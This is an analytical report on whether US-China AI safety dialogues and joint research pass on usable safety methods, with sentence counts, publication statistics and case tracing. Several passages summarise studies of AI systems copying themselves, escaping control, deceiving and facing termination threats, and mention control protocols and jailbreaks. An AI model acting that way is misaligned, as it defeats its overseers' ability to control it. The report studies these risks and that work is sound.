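The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, is the longest of the four full texts and the only one that mentions the United States and China by name. Its signatories predicted that within a year, attackers with very little capacity of their own would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, and asked governments and developers to set legally binding thresholds above which a model would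 need testing and a delayed release. They also asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so that the defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

On biology, the London group asked for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The group also wanted developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to use classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse. The statement uses more technical terms than the earlier ones, but it doesn't explain how to use the techniques it names.

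### Sorting the sentences

A simple rule makes the difference between naming and explaining easier to check. Go through a statement one sentence at a time, leaving out headings, footnotes and repeated sentences. Then ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Could an engineer carry this out from the text alone, without having to devise the procedure? If so, it is a usable method.
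2. Does it ask for research, or for money or institutions to support research, or set researchers a technical problem? If so, it belongs to a research agenda.
3. Does it ask anyone to do, require or forbid something else? If so, it is a policy demand.

Everything else counts as concern, including background information and general appeals to cooperate.

Take the passage in the London statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The signatories begin by asking developers to "research and institute" the filtering of training data, which means removing dangerous biological knowledge from the material that a model learns from. This isn't a usable method, because they don't say what to remove, how to find it or how to check that the model hasn't learned it anyway. It does ask for research, so it goes under research agenda. (It is also a policy demand, but the sorting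 stops at the first yes.)

In the next two sentences, the signatories explain that filtering is one of the few safeguards available for such models and may buy time until better ones exist. Both sentences count as concern. In the fourth, they ask for better filtering methods, tests of how well they work at full scale and open-source code, which counts as research agenda. In the last, they ask governments to help secure the most worrying datasets on pathogens, which is a policy demand. The passage therefore adds two sentences to concern, two to research agenda and one to policy demand.

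| Statement | Items sorted | Concern | Policy demand | Research agenda | Usable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 22 sentences | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 29 sentences | 10 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 61 sentences | 21 | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 3 requests in IDAIS's summary | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| London, 2026 | 78 sentences | 44 | 29 | 5 | 0 |

The Shanghai row isn't comparable with the others because it is based on a summary of requests, which leaves out the sentences that describe the danger. The other rows show how much space the signatories gave each kind of content, not how many separate requests they made. For instance, each item on London's lists of priorities opens with a short instruction that the next sentence expands.

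Another reader would probably move a few sentences between columns, but is unlikely to move any into the last one. The best candidate for the last column is the automatic check in the Venice statement, which shuts down a model when someone uses it outside its intended conditions. But an engineer would still have to work out how a program could recognise those conditions.

About a third of the Ditchley statement is about research, compared with 6% of the London one. As the dialogues turned to more immediate dangers, their statements became less like research agendas, even though they used more technical terms.

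The zeros apply only to the published statements, not to what participants discussed. The sessions in Venice covered early-warning thresholds and verification, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). A participant could have explained a verification technique in a session or at dinner without changing the published statement.

A consensus text also hides disagreements, because the drafters have to remove whatever a signatory can't accept. In London, the signatories noted that nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release, but they asked for delays and filtering rather than a ban. Readers can't tell from the statement whether any of them wanted a ban and gave way.

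### Who signed

The lists of signatories give some idea of who could have explained a method. The table uses CHAI's list for Ditchley, the names that IDAIS gives for Beijing and Venice, and the list that accompanied the Shanghai statement. (Some versions of the lists differ by a name or two.)

| | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 19 | 25 | 33 | 32 |
| Chinese, by institution or public role | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
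| Had signed an earlier statement | – | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| In junior or mid-level technical research posts | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| At companies that train frontier models | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

London is missing because Tsinghua University names only the four conveners among its signatories. They have now signed all five statements.

Chinese signatories were a small minority at Ditchley but about half of the group in Beijing and Shanghai. Only three professors from US universities signed in Beijing: Russell, his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Several of the best-known Western participants, such as Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada, so an exchange between China and the West is not always one between China and the United States.

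About two-thirds of those who signed in Shanghai had signed an earlier statement, which should help participants trust each other. But the seven people who signed all of the first four statements were the conveners, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Gleave and Heide. The most regular participants therefore mostly lead institutions, and only two of them, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work in China.

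The lists don't show who does hands-on safety research. As a rough substitute, the fourth row of the table counts assistant and associate professors in technical fields, research scientists, technical staff and doctoral students. These people are more likely than a dean or a chief executive to know why a test keeps failing. The count misses senior scientists who are still closely involved in safety research, and it may include some people whose research is not mainly about safety.

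In both Venice and Shanghai, four of the six people in this row worked at Chinese institutions, and a fifth was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. Only Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked in the United States. So if tacit knowledge passed between American and Chinese researchers at this level, it had to pass through him, unless others attended without signing.

The organisers also wanted political reach. The guide by Guest and colleagues mainly concerns dialogues among people with a technical background, which describes Ditchley fairly well. In Venice, however, the signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. These two could take a proposal to a head of government, but they were unlikely to discuss technical work such as debugging an evaluation.

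Company signatures matter because companies have many of the unpublished methods and because they could lose something by signing. Two people from Chinese companies signed in Beijing: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, and Bowman signed in Venice. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. No one from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of these four statements.

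The scientists met more executives than the lists show. In Beijing, their audience for the red lines included Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). He did not sign. A presentation like this could spread a concern or a policy idea to companies quite efficiently, but the red lines contain no method for companies to adopt.

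### From human extinction to criminal attackers

The Ditchley and Beijing statements warn of "existential" risks, which threaten humanity's survival. The word does not appear in the Venice or London statements. The Shanghai statement is about AI systems that deceive people, while the London statement is about people who use AI to attack others. The time scale also shortens, from "the coming decades" in the Ditchley statement to "the next year" in the London one.

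Part of this is a change of emphasis. The Ditchley signatories mentioned terrorists before they mentioned loss of control, and two of the Beijing red lines concern weapons and cyberattacks. The London signatories ended by warning that AI systems might escape human control, but they made no requests about it. They also did not mention red lines, although the Beijing group had promised that later dialogues would build on its list.

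The simplest explanation is that the technology changed. The London signatories wrote that AI systems could now find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that in two years these systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The Shanghai statement likewise drew on new evidence of deception. On this account, the scientists turn to whichever danger has most recently become visible, which fits the dates well.

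The London statement doesn't explain why it deals only with non-state actors. Its signatories wrote that the most dangerous abilities used to be concentrated in states. States still have those abilities, and AI could strengthen them, but the statement makes no request about how governments use AI against each other.

Politics probably explains this better. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, and either government can oppose them without admitting to anything. A Chinese scientist who needs official consent can sign a text about criminals far more comfortably than one about state hackers. American officials would also find it easier to accept a text about criminals.

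The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently. In English, they are individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks a foreign power station under a government contract would be a non-state actor under the English definition but not under the Chinese one.

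The English text warns of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference may be deliberate, but it could also be a loose translation. Similarly, in the English version of the Ditchley statement, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese version it will.

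The new subject makes it harder to share methods, since tests for cyber and biological attacks are among the riskiest for rivals to exchange. The London signatories therefore asked the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity for such tests, whereas in Venice they had wanted scientists from different countries to build verification tools together. Countries would still coordinate under the London proposal, but they would not collaborate on the testing itself.

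## Publication counts: joint papers by US and Chinese researchers

A joint paper usually takes months, far longer than signing a statement. Co-authors have to design a study, share code and data, and answer reviewers, and they can pass on tacit knowledge in the process. A paper reaches step 5 of the scale if its American and Chinese authors really shared the work. Because papers list where their authors work, anyone with a good database can count joint papers and see whether they became more common after the first dialogue in October 2023.

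Three counts come close to doing this, but two cover all AI research, and the one limited to safety ends too early.

### Three counts

Bucknall and colleagues chart the AI safety papers that researchers in the United States published each year, with the percentage that had co-authors in each foreign country. Most had no foreign co-author. Among those that did, China overtook Britain as the most frequent partner in 2017 and stayed ahead. The chart leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it can't show any effect of the dialogues. American and Chinese safety researchers were writing papers together years before the Ditchley meeting, so a joint safety paper from 2025 isn't by itself evidence of anything new.

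The chart counts a paper once for each foreign country among its authors. If ten out of 100 American papers have only a Chinese co-author and another five have both a Chinese and a British one, the chart shows 15% for China and 5% for Britain. These add up to 20%, although only 15 of the papers have foreign co-authors.

In January 2026, the magazine WIRED published a count of joint papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, 141 of the 5,290 papers had authors from both the United States and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024.

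Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover a much longer period in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, analysing 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications. They treat international research as a network in which joint papers link the participants. They find that the network was Western-led until 2009, China rose from 2010 to 2016, collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021, and the network then split into two blocs. China now publishes the most papers, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure. Marina Zhang, the study's first author, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that one cluster is forming around each country. According to the study, the partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019.

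| Count | Papers covered | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and colleagues | AI safety papers by US researchers | Ends before 2023 | China the leading foreign partner since 2017; most papers have no foreign co-author |
| WIRED | All NeurIPS papers | 2024 and 2025 | 134 joint papers, then 141 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million AI papers in the Web of Science | 2000–2025 | Two blocs from 2022 |

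The split began before the dialogues, so they can't have caused it. The dialogues haven't visibly reversed it either, but nobody could expect a few dozen scientists to change a pattern across 1.4 million papers.

Press reports sometimes make the two countries sound much closer than this. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports that researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, and concludes that the two are closely linked. But they are also the two largest producers of AI research, so they could top such a list without being especially close. If, for illustration, every paper had two authors drawn at random from around the world, with 40% of researchers in China and 30% in the United States, then 24% of papers (2 × 0.4 × 0.3) would be joint. The real share at NeurIPS is below 3%. Most of that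 gap probably has nothing to do with politics, since people tend to write papers with colleagues who work near them.

The share of joint papers can also fall while every existing US-China partnership continues, if researchers in China write many more papers with each other. The Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher and professional body in New York, told The Wire China that 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China, double the figure for 2020.

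### Could a dialogue show up in the NeurIPS count?

Joint papers at NeurIPS rose from 134 in 2024 to 141 in 2025. The conference's total rose faster, from 4,497 papers to 5,290, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025.

A two-proportion test shows whether a fall of this size is more than chance would produce. It compares the difference between the two shares with the amount by which they would normally vary if the underlying rate were the same in both years. That rate is best estimated by pooling the two conferences:

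(134 + 141) / (4,497 + 5,290) = 275 / 9,787 ≈ 2.81%

The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is then:

√(0.0281 × 0.9719 × (1/4,497 + 1/5,290)) ≈ 0.00335, or 0.34 percentage points

The observed difference is −0.31 percentage points, so z, the difference divided by the standard error, is about −0.9. Researchers usually call a change statistically significant only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 35% of the time.

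The rate may still have changed. The data fit anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point, which would be a third of all joint work, to a rise of about 0.35 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treats papers as independent, while a few well-connected laboratories may write several joint papers each.

If ten of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS 2025 had been written only because of a dialogue, they would have added 0.19 percentage points to the joint share. Without them, the count would have been 131. With either count, the change from 2024 would have been a small fall within the range of chance. The test would have needed about 196 joint papers, 55 more than the conference had, to detect a rise.

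Ten papers would also be a lot to expect from a few dozen signatories, many of whom lead institutions. The timing makes an effect even harder to see, because NeurIPS takes submissions in May for its December conference. The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 came too late to produce a paper for that year, and the Singapore meeting in late April left only a few weeks before the deadline.

A count of joint safety papers from 2024 onwards could detect an effect of the size that a dialogue might have, which a count of all joint AI papers can't. If one in twenty of the joint papers at NeurIPS were about safety (a guess, to show the arithmetic), there would be about seven a year, and ten more would more than double the number. Numbers this small vary a lot from year to year, so even a doubling would need several years of data to be convincing.

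### Joint experiments and long author lists

Anyone counting safety papers would also have to decide how to treat reports with dozens of authors. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues describe such efforts as similar to literature reviews. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the Singapore Consensus set priorities for research rather than reporting new experiments, so having contributors from both countries doesn't make them joint research.

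The counting method determines how much these reports distort a count. WIRED's method would treat each one as a single joint paper. A network analysis that links every pair of authors would give them far more weight. A report with 40 American and 10 Chinese contributors contains 400 cross-country pairs, the same number as 100 papers that each have two American and two Chinese authors.

A joint experiment leaves different traces. The paper reports new results, and its statement of contributions, if it has one, lists people in both countries as designing the study, writing the code or running the models. The code may also record who changed what. Checking this by hand is manageable for a few dozen papers but would take too long for 1.4 million.

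Papers with few authors can also be misleading. A professor in California who also holds a visiting post in Beijing may list both addresses, and a program that checks only addresses could then count a single-author paper as international collaboration. If a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley takes a job in Shanghai before finishing a paper with her supervisor, it becomes a joint paper, though only her workplace has changed.

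Researchers also have to decide whether Hong Kong counts as China, which can matter a good deal. *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports an analysis of the 5,356 papers at ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. In that analysis, mainland China accounted for 43.7%, the United States for 31.9% and Hong Kong for 7.7%.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Most US and Chinese researchers who exchange methods with each other do so through conferences like these. Politics can easily disrupt them, as a mistake in a conference handbook showed in March 2026.

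The NeurIPS Foundation, based in San Diego, published the handbook for its 2026 conference on 23 March. In it, the foundation said it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a broad US government database that lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, would no longer have been able to submit papers either, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

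Two days later, the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that researchers could not cite NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects.

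NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day. Its organisers blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and wrote on the conference's website that they had linked to a tool covering many more restrictions than they had to follow. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only "Specially Designated Nationals" and people or institutions affiliated with them. The US Treasury keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals and often uses it against militants and drug traffickers. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that earlier NeurIPS rules had already excluded those on the list. The reversal looks like a response to the boycott because it came soon after CAST's announcement, but the organisers could also have made a mistake and corrected it once people complained.

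The Computer Federation accepted the explanation, but CAST did not restore the funding, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. A Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. He also said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive.

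In 2019, the engineering society and publisher IEEE similarly withdrew a ban affecting Huawei researchers after strong opposition from Chinese academics, according to AFP's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Both times the organisers backed down quickly, which suggests they can't easily do without Chinese researchers. China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

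A permanent ban would have stopped Huawei's engineers from presenting their work at NeurIPS and getting reviewers' comments on it, though they could still have read American papers online. American researchers would have been less likely to come across Chinese methods, and both sides would have lost some of the conversations in which people explain what they left out of their papers. Tens of thousands of researchers attend the conference each year, including many of the students and engineers missing from the lists of IDAIS signatories. One of the chairs of its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets is from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. If the dialogues do pass on methods, they add a little to this much larger exchange but could hardly replace it.

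The dispute will also make the next count, at NeurIPS 2026 (6 to 12 December), harder to interpret. If the number of joint papers falls, American and Chinese researchers may have abandoned joint projects, or they may have finished them and sent the papers to other conferences because the Chinese authors needed publications that CAST would recognise. Counting papers at NeurIPS alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

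### What joint papers miss

Some of the most important exchanges between the two countries produced no joint paper. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it possible to train neural networks with many more layers. An American company paid for the work, which was done in China, but all the authors worked for Microsoft. More recently, methods from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have changed how others in the industry work, according to Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. Engineers can learn such methods by reading a paper or downloading a model, without becoming co-authors.

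Students who move abroad also carry tacit knowledge, but a paper by a Chinese student and her American supervisor at the same university counts as purely American. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) instead tracks the movement of researchers, and finds that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting the best ones.

This route between the two countries may be narrowing. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Scientists also mentioned visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme from President Trump's first term that was meant to counter economic espionage but mainly investigated scholars of Chinese heritage.

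Ren Mengye, of New York University, said that from what he had seen there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about whether they should even give a talk in China. WIRED's 141 papers show that he is too pessimistic about the number of collaborations. But a count of papers can't confirm or refute his point about talks, because publication databases don't record lectures that people decided not to give.

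### Why a joint paper can't credit a meeting

Even a perfect count of joint safety papers would not explain why people wrote them. Organisers invite scientists who are well known abroad and willing to talk to the other side, and these scientists are the most likely to have foreign co-authors anyway. Some may be invited because a co-author recommended them. If people who attended a dialogue wrote more joint papers than other researchers, their existing contacts could explain both their attendance and their papers.

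A better comparison would match each pair of scientists who met at a dialogue to a similar pair who didn't, taking account of whether they had worked together before. But there are few pairs to compare. The 13 Chinese signatories in Beijing and the three professors from US universities make only 39. If three of these pairs wrote a joint safety paper in the next two years, and only one of 39 similar pairs did, the meeting would appear to have had a threefold effect. But even if it had made no difference, the first group would have a lead at least this large by chance about three times in ten.

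The acknowledgements of a single paper could be more useful than the whole comparison. If its authors wrote that they met in Beijing and started the project there, that would be direct evidence of what the meeting contributed, especially if they had never worked together before.

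## Case tracing: safety methods that appeared on the other side

Counting papers can't show why their authors wrote them, but the documents themselves sometimes can. Case tracing means following one method through dated documents and named people to see whether a meeting helped it spread. Suppose a Chinese laboratory runs a safety test that resembles an American one. Four questions help to decide whether a dialogue had anything to do with it:

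1. Did the meeting come first? If not, it can't have introduced the method. If so, this proves little, because three dialogues had taken place by the end of 2024 and almost any recent paper comes after one of them.
2. Does the later document credit the meeting? This is the best evidence, though authors sometimes thank people out of politeness. A missing credit means less, since someone who picked up an idea over dinner may have forgotten where it came from.
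3. Was the method already public? If so, the laboratory could have learned it by reading.
4. Do the same people appear in both? If so, they had a chance to pass something on.

A shared name is weak evidence that a meeting connects two documents, because the field is so small that any two documents on international AI safety have a fair chance of sharing one. Sören Mindermann, for example, was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, advised the chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-wrote a paper with Chinese researchers that is discussed below.

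The seven cases that follow looked promising from the start. They can show that a method crossed, but not how often methods cross.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. In the framework's six stages, a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the risks, evaluates the results, adds safeguards and assigns responsibility for the process.

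The thresholds are red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model may be approaching a red line. To place a model in the green, yellow or red zone, testers consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would contribute to that harm. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release.

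In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to 18 Chinese and Western models and found that none crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
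| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

In version 1.5 of the report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models. The models solved easy and moderately hard hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning. In another experiment, a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1–5% of its training data. The reassuring results of 2025 may not have lasted. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own risk-monitoring platform.

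Some of the tools in these reports clearly came from the West. Chen and colleagues used Inspect, the British government's testing software, alongside a platform called OpenCompass. Liu and colleagues took their hacking challenges from CyBench, a set that Stanford researchers published in 2024. They justified the update partly with measurements by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. This is step 4 of the scale, because Chinese researchers ran foreign methods and credited them. But anyone could download Inspect and CyBench, so the laboratory didn't need a meeting to get them.

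The idea of a company policy with risk thresholds also came from the West and predates the dialogues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023 and the first pilot to September of that year, a month before the scientists met at Ditchley. METR lists twelve developers with such policies, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

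In February 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which has almost the same name as the Shanghai framework and similar stages. Both groups could have started from ordinary risk management, in which engineers and insurers have long identified, analysed and treated risks in roughly this order, so the resemblance doesn't show that one copied the other.

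The evidence that the colours came from a dialogue is stronger. In March 2024, the Beijing group published its red lines. Two months later, Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. According to Concordia AI, he cited the five Beijing red lines and called for tests to give early warning of them. In July 2024, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines as part of his "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability. The two organisations published their framework a year later.

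Five of the seven areas in the test report match dangers on the Beijing list. The other two are persuasion, which OpenAI's first safety framework covered in December 2023, and collusion. The most likely explanation is that Western company policies supplied most of the structure, and that the Beijing statement contributed some useful shared vocabulary rather than a method, by supplying the term "red line" and making it respectable in China.

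Zhou's yellow lines also came two months before the Venice group asked for early-warning thresholds. If that idea spread through the dialogues at all, it may have gone from China to the West. It could also have come from Google DeepMind, whose May 2024 policy described "early warning" tests.

The Shanghai dialogue can't have shaped the first test report. Chen and colleagues submitted it on 22 July 2025, the day that dialogue opened, and had stopped adding models on 10 July. Neither test report lists a dialogue in its acknowledgements, though the first lists Concordia. The framework's acknowledgements could still credit one, and a guide to thresholds is a more natural place than a test report to credit a meeting about red lines.

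The people involved had plenty of other chances to exchange ideas. Zhou, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin took part in a forum Concordia AI held in July 2024. That December, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists from over six countries to a closed workshop on AI safety testing. The workshop was closer in subject to the Shanghai test report than any IDAIS meeting was, so even strong evidence that someone had explained a test in person wouldn't point to IDAIS in particular.

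ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, concludes that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work closely. Its *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a report from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The CAICT report's discussion of new security risks cites a working paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by researchers at CISPA, a German institute.

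The Shanghai tests have reportedly been taken up outside China too. Zhou's page on Tsinghua's website describes the report by Chen and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page doesn't name the institutions, so the claim can't support a score on the scale.

### A Chinese framework that does thank a meeting

In November 2026, Concordia and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) published a companion to the framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download. Many procedures in the main framework rely on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it, which the developer can't do after releasing the weights. The companion goes through the six stages, identifies these procedures and suggests replacements. For example, it recommends that developers set the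 triggers for safety measures lower than for a closed model, because they can't add safeguards later.

Tse and colleagues thank the participants of two workshops, one at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris and another that Concordia held in Shanghai with FAR.AI, the American group that had organised the Ditchley dialogue. They also thank Stephen Casper of Harvard, the other lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for comments on the text.

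An American researcher therefore helped with a Chinese company's safety document. The Chinese authors acknowledged his help but don't record what he suggested. He might have explained how to make safeguards harder to remove, or asked for a clearer definition. The companion also cites the Singapore Consensus, but in its summary the citation serves to show that the risks are urgent rather than to borrow a technique.

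Concordia now works with Western researchers on the same subject. It is one of the institutions behind *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), along with Oxford, MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Much of Concordia's work is connecting the two sides, so it is likely to carry methods in both directions. But its staff attend many meetings and read the literature as part of their jobs, so it is very hard to say where they learned any particular method.

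### Tests against the red lines

Nine months after the Beijing dialogue, Pan Xudong, Yang Min and two co-authors at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that existing AI systems could copy themselves without human help, which one of the Beijing red lines forbids.

The Beijing dialogue came before the test and may have inspired it, but the Fudan group could also have chosen its subject independently. Western researchers were already working on the same danger. In November 2024, a month before the Fudan paper, Josh Clymer and two colleagues published an analysis on METR's website of "rogue replication", in which AI systems escape, copy themselves and acquire resources.

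The tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory seven months later seem to contradict the Fudan result, since Chen and colleagues put most models in the green zone for self-replication and none in the red. The two groups may have tested different models in different ways, but they also meant different things by a red line. In the Beijing statement, a model crosses the line by copying itself without human approval. In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and an ability that could lead to it is a reason for a yellow warning. A model that copies itself in a laboratory could therefore cross the Beijing line but not the Shanghai one.

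Researchers in China have continued this work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a later Chinese paper that tries to quantify the risk of self-replication by AI agents, and Liu and colleagues added a test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at two Beijing institutes, wrote about red lines to prevent existential risks from AI. Zeng Yi also co-wrote Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of tests for severe risks written entirely by researchers at Chinese institutions. If the Beijing statement encouraged any of this, its main effect was inside China, which would be valuable but is different from transferring a safety method between the two countries.

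The only visible Western response to the Fudan paper is a citation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Fudan result as a reason for concern when it warns that AI agents might copy themselves onto new machines. Step 4 would be someone in the West running the Fudan test, and the citation doesn't show that anyone did.

Pan signed an IDAIS statement in July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him at the Shanghai dialogue, seven months after his paper appeared. The dates make it more likely that his test led to the invitation than that the dialogues led him to the test.

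### A joint paper from a workshop

The paper by Clymer and colleagues is the best-documented link between the dialogues and joint work. It starts from the Beijing red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval. Clymer and colleagues note that nobody had said what meaningful approval would involve. To work this out, the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking.

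Clymer, an American now at the Californian group Redwood Research, wrote the resulting paper with twelve others. Six of them worked at Chinese institutions, including Pan and Yang from Fudan and Lu Chaochao from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Clymer had written about rogue replication in November 2024, Pan and Yang had tested for it that December, and by April 2025 the three were co-authors.

They describe two thresholds. AI agents pass the first when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Agents pass the second when they can quickly improve themselves, or other systems, enough to be able to cause a catastrophe. "Quickly" means within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical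 skills.

Before the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers. Before the second, they should be ready to tell their own governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and have enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing the software.

The answers to the four questions are unusually good here. The meeting came before the paper, the authors credit it, and the recommendations were new, though many of the ideas behind them were not. Five of the authors had organised the dialogues or later signed the Shanghai statement, so the paper and the dialogues involved some of the same people.

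The weakness is that the paper contains recommendations rather than a method. It describes the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action" and proposes no specific measure for the second one. A developer who wanted to detect misuse of computing power would need other sources, such as the AI control research the paper cites. Control protocols are ways to get useful work from a model while preventing it from doing serious damage, even if it is trying to. Redwood had published its main paper on them in December 2023.

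No public programme shows that Clymer explained control protocols to colleagues from Shanghai at a workshop, which would be step 3, though a workshop would have been a good place to do it. The paper names Clymer and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum as core contributors and lists the rest alphabetically, so it is hard to tell how far the authors shared the writing. The paper counts as step 5 if that step includes joint policy analysis, but nobody built or tested anything together.

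Lu and a co-author, Duan Yawen of Concordia, later helped with the first Shanghai test report, which includes tests for uncontrolled AI research. They could have drawn on the workshop for that report, but the acknowledgements don't mention it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory might have chosen the subject anyway.

### Verification research after Venice

The Venice group wanted international teams to develop ways of checking claims about AI systems. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the whole event as an effort to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. Of the work this involves, verification most needs engineers. Meetings should also help most with verification, since both governments have to trust the result.

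One search for joint US-Chinese verification projects after Venice found none, but the search was limited. It did not cover government or foundation grant records, so it can't show who, if anyone, funded such research. A project that is at an early stage or touches on AI chip design might also leave no public trace.

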